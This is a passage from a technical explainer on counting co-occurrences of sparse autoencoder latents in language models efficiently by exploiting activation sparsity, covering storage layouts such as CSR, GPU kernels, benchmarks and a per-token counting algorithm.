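# Counting sparse autoencoder feature co-occurrence efficiently by exploiting activation sparsity

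## What is being counted, and why is the direct method expensive?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Each part is a latent, one unit of the SAE's hidden layer (many papers call it a feature). One latent might respond to mentions of dogs, another to the word "panic". An SAE has thousands or millions of latents, but usually only dozens or a few hundred respond to any one word. Two latents co-occur when both respond to the same piece of text, and their co-occurrence count is the number of times this happens across a large body of text.

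Researchers usually want this count for every pair of latents, which takes a lot of simple arithmetic. An SAE with 24,576 latents, an ordinary size for a small language model, has about 302 million pairs, and reliable counts require millions of words of text.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for every token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still commonly studied because it is small, this vector has 768 entries. A single entry rarely stands for one recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector as a combination of a few directions from a much longer list, and these directions tend to be easier to interpret than the entries.

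The rewriting takes two steps. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns the model's vector x into a vector z with one entry per latent, and a decoder then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b to bring x̂ close to x and push most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is the activation strength of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. A token's L0 is the number of nonzero entries in its z. L0 can also mean the average of this number over many tokens.

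A latent is active on a token when its entry in z is above zero, which is how Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) define the term in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. Which entries end up at zero depends on the activation function, the last operation in the encoder. Four are in common use:

- ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is active whenever its encoder value is positive, and a penalty on total activation strength during training keeps such latents few.
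- TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a whole batch of n tokens during training, and afterwards applies one threshold to all latents.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) brought to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that training has fitted to that particular latent.

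Only TopK fixes the number of active latents per token. Strictly, it sets a maximum, because the code of Gao and colleagues also applies a ReLU, which would remove a negative value from the top k, but they report that the k largest values are almost always positive. BatchTopK fixes only the average during training, so the number can vary between tokens. Bussmann and colleagues saw a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. A token with 80 active latents adds to 80 × 80 = 6,400 entries in a table of all pairs, while a token with one active latent adds to one entry.

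### The table of counts

Suppose that T tokens pass through the model and then through an SAE with m latents. Stacking the resulting vectors z, one row per token, gives the activation matrix X, with T rows and m columns. Its binary version B holds 1 wherever X is above zero and 0 elsewhere. Latents i and j are both active on token t exactly when the product of their two entries in row t of B equals 1, so their co-occurrence count is the sum of these products over all tokens:

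c_ij = Σ_t b_ti · b_tj

This is the rule for multiplying matrices, so the whole table of counts is C = BᵀB, where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped. C is a symmetric m × m matrix, and its diagonal entry c_ii is the number of tokens on which latent i is active.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) computes the same product from the activation strengths, XᵀX, and uses it to measure how often latents are active together. But the entries of XᵀX grow with both the strength and the frequency of the activations, so a plain count requires B.

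A miniature case with four tokens and three latents shows the mechanics:

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Latents 1 and 2 are each active on three tokens and latent 3 on one, so the diagonal entries of C are 3, 3 and 1. Off the diagonal, c₁₂ = 2, c₂₃ = 1 and c₁₃ = 0.

Raw counts favour latents that are active often, so researchers usually convert them into a measure of similarity. Two common ones need nothing beyond C and T:

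- Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents are active, divided by the number on which at least one is: c_ij / (c_ii + c_jj − c_ij).
- Lift is the observed count divided by the count expected if the two latents were independent: c_ij · T / (c_ii · c_jj).

In the miniature case, the two measures rank the pairs differently. Latents 1 and 2 have a higher Jaccard similarity than latents 2 and 3 (0.50 against 0.33) but a lower lift (0.89 against 1.33). Their lift is lower because each is active on three out of four tokens, so they would overlap a good deal by chance.

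### What researchers do with the counts

One use of co-occurrence counts is to find related latents. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom linked latents of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b (a small open model from Google) by Jaccard similarity. Most latents were largely independent, but a small fraction formed clusters, such as one for the months of the year. In another cluster, the latents for "some of" and "all of" were active together on phrases like "many of", which suggests the pair has a meaning neither latent has alone.

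Co-occurrence can also be counted over spans longer than a token. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active within the same block of 256 tokens, and found large groups of latents, including one for code and mathematics. All five similarity measures it tried can be computed from the table of counts alone. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) counted over whole documents to study the text rather than the model. In a sample of 5,000 internet comments, latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for race, gender and religion.

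Papers from 2026 also use the counts as inputs to larger pipelines. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups latents into 814 clusters to describe a model's training data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 as a sign that two latents may be redundant. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by amplifying or suppressing a latent. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) includes co-activation rates among the statistics it computes for each latent.

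### The cost of the direct method

The direct method computes C = BᵀB by storing every entry of the activation matrix, including the zeros, and using ordinary matrix multiplication.

Storage is then T·m values. Each entry of C is a sum of T products, and C has m² entries, so computing C takes T·m² multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition). Doubling the number of tokens doubles the work, and doubling the number of latents quadruples it. C is symmetric, so a program can skip nearly half of the multiply-adds, but the work still grows at the same rate.

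The table below applies these formulas to 10 million tokens. The last column assumes a processor that sustains 10 trillion multiply-adds a second, a rate that a single graphics card can reach. The largest case matches the 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

| Latents (m) | Stored values (T·m) | Multiply-adds (T·m²) | Time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,576 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 10 minutes |
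| 131,072 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5 hours |
| 16 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 8 years |

For a small SAE, storage is the first obstacle. The arithmetic takes only ten minutes, but 246 billion values at four bytes each fill nearly a terabyte for just one layer of one small model. As the SAE widens, arithmetic becomes an obstacle too, because it grows with the square of m while storage grows in proportion to m.

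### A worked case: GPT-2 small

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran into the storage problem in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, when they studied how the latents in one layer of GPT-2 small relate to the latents in the next. They used existing SAEs for all 12 layers, each with 24,576 latents, and 10 million tokens of text. That makes 12 × 24,576 × 10,000,000, or about 3 trillion activations, which would take up roughly 12 terabytes at four bytes each. Balcells and colleagues judged it infeasible to cache them all.

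Using fewer tokens would have reduced the computation but made the counts less reliable, because most latents are active so rarely that a given pair is seldom active together. For the SAEs of layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs were active together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the share fell to 86%. Balcells and colleagues thought correlations based on so few joint activations might be spurious. Increasing the sample to 100 million tokens hardly changed the correlations, with a mean absolute difference of 0.00019, so they settled on 10 million.

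Their way around the storage problem was to keep running totals and never hold more than a small part of the activations. For one pair of adjacent layers the procedure goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of 32 sequences of 128 tokens, 4,096 tokens in all, through the language model.
2. Pass the model's vectors at the two layers through the two SAEs, and hold the resulting activations in memory.
3. Compute the batch's statistics for every pair made of one latent from each layer, and add them to the running totals. For Pearson correlation these include counts, sums and sums of squares.
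4. Repeat with the next batch until the text runs out.
5. Compute the final similarity of each pair from the totals.

The result is exact, because every quantity involved is a sum over tokens, and a sum over all tokens equals the sum of the batch sums. For the counts, C = Σ B_bᵀB_b, where B_b is the slice of B that belongs to batch b. Pearson correlation works the same way. If x and y are the activation strengths of two latents, their correlation is

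r = (T·Σxy − Σx·Σy) / √[(T·Σx² − (Σx)²)(T·Σy² − (Σy)²)]

and each sum in it can grow batch by batch.

Here the two latents in a pair come from different layers, so the table is the product of one layer's binary matrix with the next layer's, and it is not symmetric. After activations below 20% of a latent's maximum are set to zero, the table's entries give three further measures: Jaccard similarity, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier latent's active tokens on which the later latent is also active. Necessity is the share of the later latent's active tokens on which the earlier latent is also active, so a value close to 1 means that the later latent is almost never active without the earlier one. For example, a layer-2 latent for Estonia had a necessity of at least 0.999 with two layer-1 latents, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names with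 a focus on Estonia.

Batching reduces the memory for activations to about 200 million values for the two layers, or 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each, but the totals must stay in memory, with about 604 million entries per statistic for a pair of layers. Batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic. With ordinary multiplication, about 2,440 batches take the same 6.0 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds as one large multiplication, and all 11 pairs of adjacent layers take 6.6 × 10¹⁶ for the binary counts alone. That is about two hours at the rate assumed above, which is tolerable for GPT-2 small, but the same method would be infeasible for an SAE with millions of latents.

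### Almost every multiplication involves a zero

Nearly all of this arithmetic has no effect on the result. One SAE for Gemma 2 27B has about 131,000 latents, and in a measurement on web text, an average of 134 of them (0.1%) were active per token. A row of B for this SAE therefore holds about 134 ones, and the rest are zeros.

A product of two entries in that row is nonzero only if both entries are ones. With 134 active latents, this holds for 134² ≈ 18,000 of the 17.2 billion combinations, or about one in a million. The other multiplications add zero to a running total, so a method that visits only the nonzero entries could skip them and produce exactly the same table. The average number of nonzero products per token is at least 18,000, because tokens with many active latents contribute disproportionately, but even several times that number would be a tiny fraction of 17.2 billion.

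Other SAEs of the same general kind are less sparse than this one. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and aimed for an L0 of 80 or 160. At those settings, between 0.12% and 1% of the latents are active. At 1%, one product in 10,000 is nonzero.

### Why ordinary neurons do not offer the same saving

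A language model's own neurons rarely output exactly zero. GPT-2 uses an activation function called GELU (*Ghost in the Kernel*, 2026), which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. That probability is always positive, so a negative input gives a small negative output, such as about −0.16 for an input of −1 and −0.004 for an input of −3. More recent models mostly use GELU or the similar SiLU inside gated layers. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that these models have many activations near zero but none exactly zero. If "active" means nonzero, then B consists almost entirely of ones, nearly every count equals T, and the table is useless despite the computation needed to build it.

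Someone must therefore decide which small values to treat as zero. Szatkowski and colleagues keep only the largest activations in a vector, as many as are needed to reach a chosen share of its total magnitude, and then check how far the model's test scores fall. Co-occurrence counts based on this rule would depend on the share chosen.

Some models have neurons whose activations are often exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) examines two models that use ReLU², which squares the output of a ReLU. About 82% of activations were zero in a model with 162 million parameters, and about 93% in Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion. Skipping the zeros saves computation, but far less than for an SAE. If 18% of neurons are active on a token, about one in 31 products of two activations is nonzero, and if 7% are active, about one in 200.

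Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, counted co-occurrences among ordinary neurons over 10 million prompts to Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they looked only at the final token, estimated how much each neuron influenced the model's prediction, and made the data sparse by keeping only the top five neurons in each of 30 layers. This left 150 of about 430,000 neurons (0.035%), a smaller share than in the Gemma and Qwen3 SAEs above. The counts record which neurons mattered together for a prediction, and a neuron that ranked sixth in its layer counts as absent however strongly it fired.

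## How can the activations be stored so that only the nonzero ones take space?

Sparse storage lists only the nonzero activations, with each one's position in the activation matrix and usually its value, so a program can skip the zeros. Any entry missing from the list is zero. Three layouts are common for SAE activations, and they differ mainly in how they record which token an entry belongs to.

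### Three layouts for the same activations

The miniature case from the previous section looks like this with activation strengths in place of the ones:

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0 |

A coordinate list (often called COO) holds one triple of token, latent and value for each nonzero entry:

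(1, 1, 2.1), (1, 2, 0.4), (2, 1, 1.3), (3, 2, 0.9), (3, 3, 3.0), (4, 1, 0.7), (4, 2, 1.6)

The triples can be in any order, so several processors can each produce part of the list, and the parts can then be joined end to end. The drawback is that the list repeats a token's number once for every latent active on it.

Compressed sparse row (CSR) avoids the repetition. It sorts the entries by token and replaces the token numbers with a short array of offsets:

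- Latents: 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2
- Values: 2.1, 0.4, 1.3, 0.9, 3.0, 0.7, 1.6
- Offsets: 0, 2, 3, 5, 7

Each offset is the position where a token's entries begin, counting from zero. Token 3's offset is 3 and the next token's is 5, so token 3's entries are at positions 3 and 4, which hold latents 2 and 3. The final offset, 7, is the total number of entries. Sorting by latent rather than token would give an inverted index, which suits other tasks.

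The third layout gives every token the same number of slots. With two slots per token, the example becomes:

| Token | Latents | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2.1, 0.4 |
| 2 | 1, empty | 1.3, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 0.9, 3.0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 0.7, 1.6 |

This layout needs no offsets, because multiplying a token's index by k gives the position of its first slot. It suits TopK SAEs, which fill all k slots on almost every token. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) provide code for their TopK variant that uses this layout, with one array for the latents' indices and another for their strengths. They trained a single SAE to reconstruct well with any number of active latents up to 128. If a program sorts each token's slots strongest first, it can store such an SAE's activations once and later read only the first 32 or 64 slots.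 With an ordinary SAE, keeping only the strongest activations can bias the co-occurrence counts.

None of the layouts saves space in an example this small. The full table has 12 numbers, while the coordinate list has 21, CSR has 19 and the slots have 16. Sparse storage saves space only when most entries are zero.

### Bytes per entry

In CSR, each active latent takes up the bytes of its index plus the bytes of its value. A 2-byte unsigned integer can hold indices from 0 to 65,535, which is enough for an SAE with up to 65,536 latents, including the GPT-2 small SAEs with 24,576. An SAE with 131,072 latents needs 17 bits per index, and the next standard integer size is 4 bytes.

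A signed 2-byte integer only goes up to 32,767. In many programs, a number that is too large wraps around without an error, so latent 65,536 becomes latent 0 and its co-occurrences are counted for the wrong latent. An SAE with exactly 65,536 latents uses every unsigned 2-byte number, leaving none to mark an empty slot, so the program has to mark the slot with an activation of zero or store the number of active latents for each token. Many sparse matrix libraries accept only 4-byte or 8-byte indices, and the code of Balagansky and colleagues uses 8-byte ones. The extra bytes matter little for a small batch in memory. For a large file, a program can write 2-byte numbers and widen them when it loads a batch.

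Values usually take 4 or 2 bytes each. The 2-byte formats round the strengths slightly, but this rarely matters for counting because an entry's presence in the list already shows that the latent was active. A plain count doesn't need the values, so a program can store only each latent's index, which takes 2 bytes.

Dropping the values is safe if "active" means nonzero, or if the program applies a fixed cutoff before writing. Without them, the program can't compute Pearson correlations or change the cutoff later. A cutoff relative to each latent's maximum, like the 20% one that Balcells and colleagues used, requires either stored values or a separate first pass, because the maximum is unknown until the whole text has gone through the model.

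CSR offsets must be large enough to hold the total number of stored entries. With 64 active latents per token, a signed 4-byte offset overflows after about 33.5 million tokens. Longer texts need 8-byte offsets or several files.

### Storage for a billion tokens

Over 1 billion tokens, the full activation matrix of an SAE with 65,536 latents and an average L0 of 64 has 65.5 trillion entries, of which 64 billion are nonzero.

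| Layout | Bytes per active latent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2-byte values | | 131 TB |
| Dense, one bit per entry | | 8.2 TB |
| Coordinate list: 4-byte token, 2-byte latent, 2-byte value | 8 | 512 GB |
| CSR: 2-byte latent, 4-byte value | 6 | 384 GB |
| CSR: 2-byte latent, 2-byte value | 4 | 256 GB |
| CSR: 2-byte latent, no value | 2 | 128 GB |

For CSR, 8-byte offsets add another 8 GB. With 2-byte latent numbers and 2-byte values, CSR takes about 1/512 of the space of the dense matrix. In general, the dense matrix is larger by a factor of

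(m × v) / (L0 × (i + v))

where m is the number of latents, v the bytes per value and i the bytes per latent number. The factor grows with the width of the SAE as long as L0 stays the same.

The one-bit version takes less space than the usual dense matrix, but still 64 times as much as a list of 2-byte latent numbers. A 2-byte number has 16 bits, so the two would take the same space if one latent in 16 were active, a density of 6.25%. The SAEs in the previous section have densities of 1% or less.

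If every token has exactly 64 active latents, fixed slots take the same space as CSR without the offsets. A JumpReLU SAE that averages 64 might need several hundred slots per token to fit the tokens with the most active latents. With 512 slots of 4 bytes each, the file would grow to 2 TB, and seven-eighths of it would be empty.

### The GPT-2 case again

Storing only the nonzero values would also greatly reduce the 3 trillion activations that Balcells and colleagues judged infeasible to cache. *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, the post that released the 12 SAEs they used, lists the average L0 for each layer. It rises from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth, and is 54 and 59 in the last two. The averages sum to about 505 active latents per token out of 294,912, or 0.17%.

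Ten million tokens therefore produce about 5 billion nonzero activations. At 4 bytes each, these take 20 GB, plus about half a gigabyte for offsets, which an ordinary laptop could hold. The dense version with 4-byte values would take roughly 12 TB. The 100 million tokens that Balcells and colleagues used to check their correlations would take about 200 GB in the sparse format.

The L0 figures may not carry over exactly, because the SAEs were trained on OpenWebText, while Balcells and colleagues ran them on another dataset, the Pile. But even twice as many active latents would need only 40 GB, so storing the activations was feasible as long as the zeros were left out. The activations would have taken much less space than the results, since the four similarity measures for all 11 pairs of adjacent layers came to about 100 GB.

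### How a graphics card builds CSR

The encoder's output is dense at first, because the encoder has to compute a number for every latent to determine which ones are active. For a batch of 4,096 tokens and 65,536 latents, this output takes about 1.1 GB at 4 bytes per number. The program can delete the dense output after extracting its nonzero entries, so only one batch at a time is stored in dense form.

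A graphics card (GPU) extracts the entries in three steps:

1. Count the nonzero entries in each token's row. In the miniature case, the counts are 2, 1, 2 and 2.
2. Compute the cumulative sum of the counts, starting from zero. This gives the offsets 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the last one shows how much memory to reserve.
3. Write the number and strength of each active latent into its token's stretch of the arrays.

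Thousands of small processes run these steps in parallel, and several may work on different parts of the same row. To keep them from overwriting each other, the program gives each token a shared counter. A process that finds three active latents raises the counter by three and writes to the three places it has reserved. The processes finish in no fixed order, so a token's latents may be stored unsorted. This does not affect the co-occurrence counts, but some sparse matrix routines require sorted rows.

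To train their 16-million-latent SAE in 2024, Gao and colleagues wrote two main kernels (programs that run on a GPU) that exploit sparsity. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and the other multiplies two dense matrices but computes the result only at chosen positions. With these kernels, the encoder's forward pass was the only large dense operation left in a training step, so computation could in theory fall by up to a factor of six. In practice, the encoder took up much of the remaining computation, and its dense output took up much of the memory. Counting co-occurrences also requires running the encoder on every token, so sparse storage doesn't remove this computation.

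### What the 2026 benchmarks measured

The overhead of building CSR was measured in 2026 for a set of JumpReLU SAE kernels written in Triton, a GPU programming language. The kernels speed up the SAE's decoder by adding up only the directions of the active latents, instead of multiplying every entry of z, including the zeros, by the decoder matrix.

The kernels come in two versions. Exact allocation follows the three steps above and reserves only the memory it needs. Fixed allocation skips the first two steps and gives every token a set number of slots, 512 by default. The table shows the time to decode 32 tokens on an Nvidia RTX 4090, including conversion to sparse form. The SAE has 65,536 latents, an L0 of 64 and vectors with 768 entries.

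| Method | Time (milliseconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Dense multiplication | 0.288 | 1.0× |
| PyTorch's own sparse routines | 0.210 | 1.4× |
| Exact allocation | 0.151 | 1.9× |
| Fixed allocation, with overflow check | 0.115 | 2.5× |
| Fixed allocation, without check | 0.041 | 7.0× |

When CSR already exists, sparse decoding alone is 12.8 times as fast as dense decoding, which implies it takes about 0.02 milliseconds. By that estimate, about 85% of the time for exact allocation is spent building CSR. Much of the delay occurs because the CPU must wait for the GPU to finish counting before it can reserve the memory.

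The advantage shrinks as more latents become active. These speedups are for decoding alone, with 65,536 latents:

| Active latents per token | Density | Speedup over dense |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.10% | 12.8× |
| 256 | 0.39% | 5.0× |
| 1,024 | 1.56% | 1.7× |
| 4,096 | 6.25% | 0.6× |

Dense multiplication therefore becomes faster than the sparse kernel at a density somewhere between 1.6% and 6.25%. This crossover density is lower if the time to build the CSR matrix is included. Increasing the number of latents favors the sparse kernel. With L0 held at 64, its speedup rises from 1.5× at 4,096 latents to 22.5× at 131,072.

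On five published SAEs for Gemma and Qwen models, fixed allocation with the check was 2.5 to 14.5 times as fast as the dense version. These figures seem to cover only the decoding step. The encoder's multiplication is as large as the decoder's and remains dense, so a faster decoder alone could hardly do more than double the speed of the whole SAE. All timings come from one graphics card without a fixed clock speed, so the ratios are more reliable than the absolute times.

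None of these benchmarks measures pair counting, which doesn't use the decoder. Decoding a token with 64 active latents takes 64 × 768 ≈ 49,000 multiply-adds on long, contiguous rows of numbers. Counting its pairs takes at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 additions, but these are scattered across a table with billions of entries. GPUs handle these two memory access patterns very differently, so the speedups and the crossover density may not hold for counting.

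The time to build CSR does apply to counting, because a counting program needs the same conversion. In the example above, the conversion with exact allocation takes about 0.13 milliseconds for 32 tokens, or 4 microseconds per token. A billion tokens would take a little over an hour at that rate.

### Falling back to dense multiplication

A program can use different methods for different parts of its data. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) switches between sparse and dense multiplication layer by layer. It uses cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs. They read the input to one layer's feed-forward block and help reconstruct the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Qwen3-8B has 32,768 latents in each of 36 layers and keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents per token across all layers combined.

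The total number of active latents is fixed, but it is divided unevenly among the layers. Layer 16 averages 14.4 active latents per token, and layer 36 only 0.9. A fixed number of slots per layer would waste space in some layers and overflow in others. Zhuo and colleagues therefore use a coordinate list with four arrays, which hold the value, token, latent and layer of each entry. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, the list holds about 2.9 million of 9.7 billion possible entries. Its length is known in advance, so the program can skip the counting and waiting that slow down exact allocation.

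Before multiplying a layer's activations, the program checks whether the fraction of nonzero activations exceeds a maximum set by the user. If it does, the program uses ordinary dense multiplication for that layer, which protects training from a sudden slowdown if the activations stop being sparse. A program that counts feature pairs could apply the same test to each batch, with a maximum suited to counting.

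Zhuo and colleagues cut the time for a training step on 128 GPUs from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds, a 2.9× speedup. Part of the speedup came from changing how the GPUs divide the work so that they exchange only the active latents. With this change and dense multiplication, a step took 0.55 seconds, a 1.9× speedup. The best sparse kernel gave a further speedup of about 1.6×.

### When a token has more active latents than slots

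Fixed slots can lose activations without warning. If a JumpReLU SAE has 80 active latents on a token and the layout has 64 slots, the unchecked Triton kernel drops the last 16 and continues, so the output looks normal but is wrong.

Slots go to whichever parallel process reserves them first, so the dropped latents aren't necessarily the weakest, and two runs on the same text could keep different ones. A token that keeps only 64 of its 80 latents adds to 4,096 entries in the table of counts instead of 6,400, so losing 20% of its latents removes 36% of its co-occurrences. These losses occur only in the tokens with the most active latents.

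Each token's counter continues to rise after its slots are full, so it ends at the true number of active latents. To check that no token ran out of slots, the program compares the highest counter in the batch with the number of slots and stops with an error if the counter is higher. This check raises the time from 0.041 to 0.115 milliseconds in the example above, because the main processor again has to wait for a result from the GPU, but the method is still faster than exact allocation. A program that writes activations to disk could avoid most of the waiting by keeping the highest count on the GPU and reading it once per file.

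Spare slots take little memory on the GPU. For a batch of 1,024 tokens, allocating 512 slots per token added only 2.7 MB to the 483 MB used with exact allocation, most of which held the dense encoder output and the decoder matrix. On disk, the empty slots would accumulate across batches, so it makes sense to convert each batch to CSR before saving it.

TopK SAEs avoid this problem as long as the layout has k slots, but an SAE split across many GPUs can lose latents earlier, when the top k are selected. Gao and colleagues split their largest SAE into 512 parts and, to reduce communication, capped the number of top-k candidates each part could contribute. If too many of a token's strongest latents are in the same part, some are lost. Zhuo and colleagues let each GPU contribute as many candidates as the whole token may keep. This takes more communication but guarantees the exact result, because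 no GPU can hold more of the selected latents than the token keeps.

### How current tools cache activations

The open-source library delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, uses language models to write explanations of latents. It first runs a language model and its SAEs over text and saves the active latents. *Automated Interpretability*, the library's documentation, recommends using at least 10 million tokens. The saved files hold a coordinate list in two arrays, "activations" and "locations", and the text in a third, "tokens".

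*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) used this approach on 10 million tokens, with SAEs that had fewer than 60 active latents per token. That gives fewer than 600 million entries, even for an SAE with 131,072 latents. A coordinate list with two 4-byte positions and one 2-byte value per entry would take less than 6 GB, compared with 2.6 TB for a dense matrix of 2-byte values.

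The library divides its files by latent, so each file covers one range of latents over the whole text. This keeps all of a latent's activations in one place, which is convenient for explaining it. But the latents active on one token may be spread over several files, so a counting program has to regroup the activations by token before it can find every pair.

A cache also fixes the choice of text and the length of the stretches the model reads. Paulo and colleagues ran the model on stretches of 256 tokens, and 15% of the latents in a 131,072-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B never activated. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, the share fell to 5%. With 256-token stretches of text closer to the SAE's training data, it was 1%. A latent that never activates has no co-occurrences to count. Changing the length requires running the model again, not just reprocessing the saved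 activations, because the model's vectors depend on the preceding text.

### When recomputing beats storing

Instead of caching the activations, one can rerun the model whenever new counts are needed. The choice depends mostly on the size of the model and how often the same activations will be reused.

For GPT-2 small, recomputing the activations takes little time. The model's layers contain about 85 million weights and the 12 encoders another 226 million, and each weight requires roughly one multiply-add per token. Ten million tokens therefore require about 3 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds, which take five minutes at the rate of 10 trillion a second assumed in the previous section. Storing 20 GB of activations would be feasible but would save little time. If a single pass is enough, the activations don't need to be stored, because running totals like those of Balcells and colleagues can be updated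 during the pass.

By the same estimate, running a model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens would take about nine days on one graphics card. Reading 256 GB of stored activations from a drive at 2 GB a second takes about two minutes. Caching the activations is therefore worthwhile as soon as a researcher wants to try a second cutoff, a different similarity measure or longer windows of text.

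Storage also grows with the number of SAEs. One suite for Llama-3.1-8B has 256, and at 256 GB each, their activations on a billion tokens would take up 66 TB. Storing activations only for the few layers under study and recomputing the rest when needed would be more practical.

Some projects need the model's own vectors, for instance to train or compare SAEs. These vectors are dense, so they take much more space. A vector with 4,096 entries takes about 8 kilobytes at 2 bytes per entry, compared with 256 bytes for 64 active latents in CSR. Zhuo and colleagues needed 72 such vectors for every token, an input and an output for each of 36 layers. Storing them for all 3.2 billion training tokens would have taken nearly 2 petabytes. They instead generated the vectors during training and held those of only 163,840 tokens at a time.

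## How does a sparse matrix product count every pair at once?

A sparse matrix product can count pairs one token at a time. For each token, the program lists the active latents and adds 1 to the count of every pair on the list. It skips the inactive latents but produces the same table as the direct method, C = BᵀB.

The number of additions depends on how many latents are active per token, not on how many the SAE has. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, this can require about a million times less arithmetic than dense multiplication. The running time falls only about a hundred-fold on an Nvidia H100, because GPUs perform dense multiplication far more efficiently than scattered additions.

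### One token adds 1 to k² cells

The formula c_ij = Σ_t b_ti · b_tj gives one cell of the table. The same sum for all cells at once is a sum of T tables, one per token:

C = BᵀB = Σ_t b_tᵀ b_t

Here b_t is row t of B. The term b_tᵀ b_t is an outer product, an m × m table in which cell (i, j) holds the product of the row's entries i and j. That product is 1 if both latents are active on the token and 0 otherwise, so a token with k active latents adds 1 to k² cells. Of these, k are on the diagonal, where each latent is paired with itself. The others count each of the token's k(k − 1)/2 pairs twice, because the table is symmetric.

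The rows of B can also represent units other than tokens, such as sentences. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) marks a latent as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold specific to that latent. The same product then counts the sentences in which both latents of each pair are present.

### A five-token example

Suppose an SAE has four latents, A to D, and the text has five tokens. (In this example, the letters name latents, not the matrices B and C.)

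| Token | Active latents | k | k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | A, D | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | B, C | 2 | 4 |

Token 1 adds 1 to the cells AA, AB, BA and BB. Token 2 adds 1 to all nine cells formed by A, B and C, and token 3 only to CC. After all five tokens, the table of counts is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
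| **B** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal of any co-occurrence table must match the latents' frequencies, which here are 3, 3, 3 and 1. A program can check this by counting the frequencies separately while it runs the encoder. A mismatch shows that activations went missing between the encoder and the table.

Second, the cells must add up to the sum of k² over the tokens, and both totals are 22 in the example. In CSR storage, k is the difference between two neighbouring offsets, so the program can compute the expected total without reading any latents. A total that is too low often means that parallel processes overwrote each other's additions. A total of 16 here would mean that the program had filled only the diagonal and one side of it, since each token then adds k(k + 1)/2.

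If the total is wrong, row sums help locate the error. Row A adds up to 7, the number of active latents on A's three tokens (2 + 3 + 2).

### The algorithm, token by token

The per-token form translates directly into code:

```
C = table of m × m zeros
for each token t:
    S = list of latents active on t
    for each i in S:
        for each j in S:
            C[i, j] = C[i, j] + 1
```

To fill only half of the table, the program can sort S and let j start at i. This nearly halves the additions.

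*Dimension Independent Matrix Square using MapReduce (DIMSUM)* (Bosagh Zadeh and Carlsson, 2014) describes the same procedure, run on a cluster of machines, as the naive way to compute AᵀA. One set of machines reads the rows and sends out a product for every pair of nonzero entries in a row, and another set adds up the products for each pair of columns.

The per-token form reads each activation once, in order, but writes to scattered cells. A token with active latents 12, 40,503 and 98,117 updates nine cells in three distant rows. Parallel processes working on different tokens may also update the same cell at the same time. To avoid losing additions, they need atomic operations, in which the hardware finishes one update of a cell before starting the next.

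### Gustavson's row-by-row form

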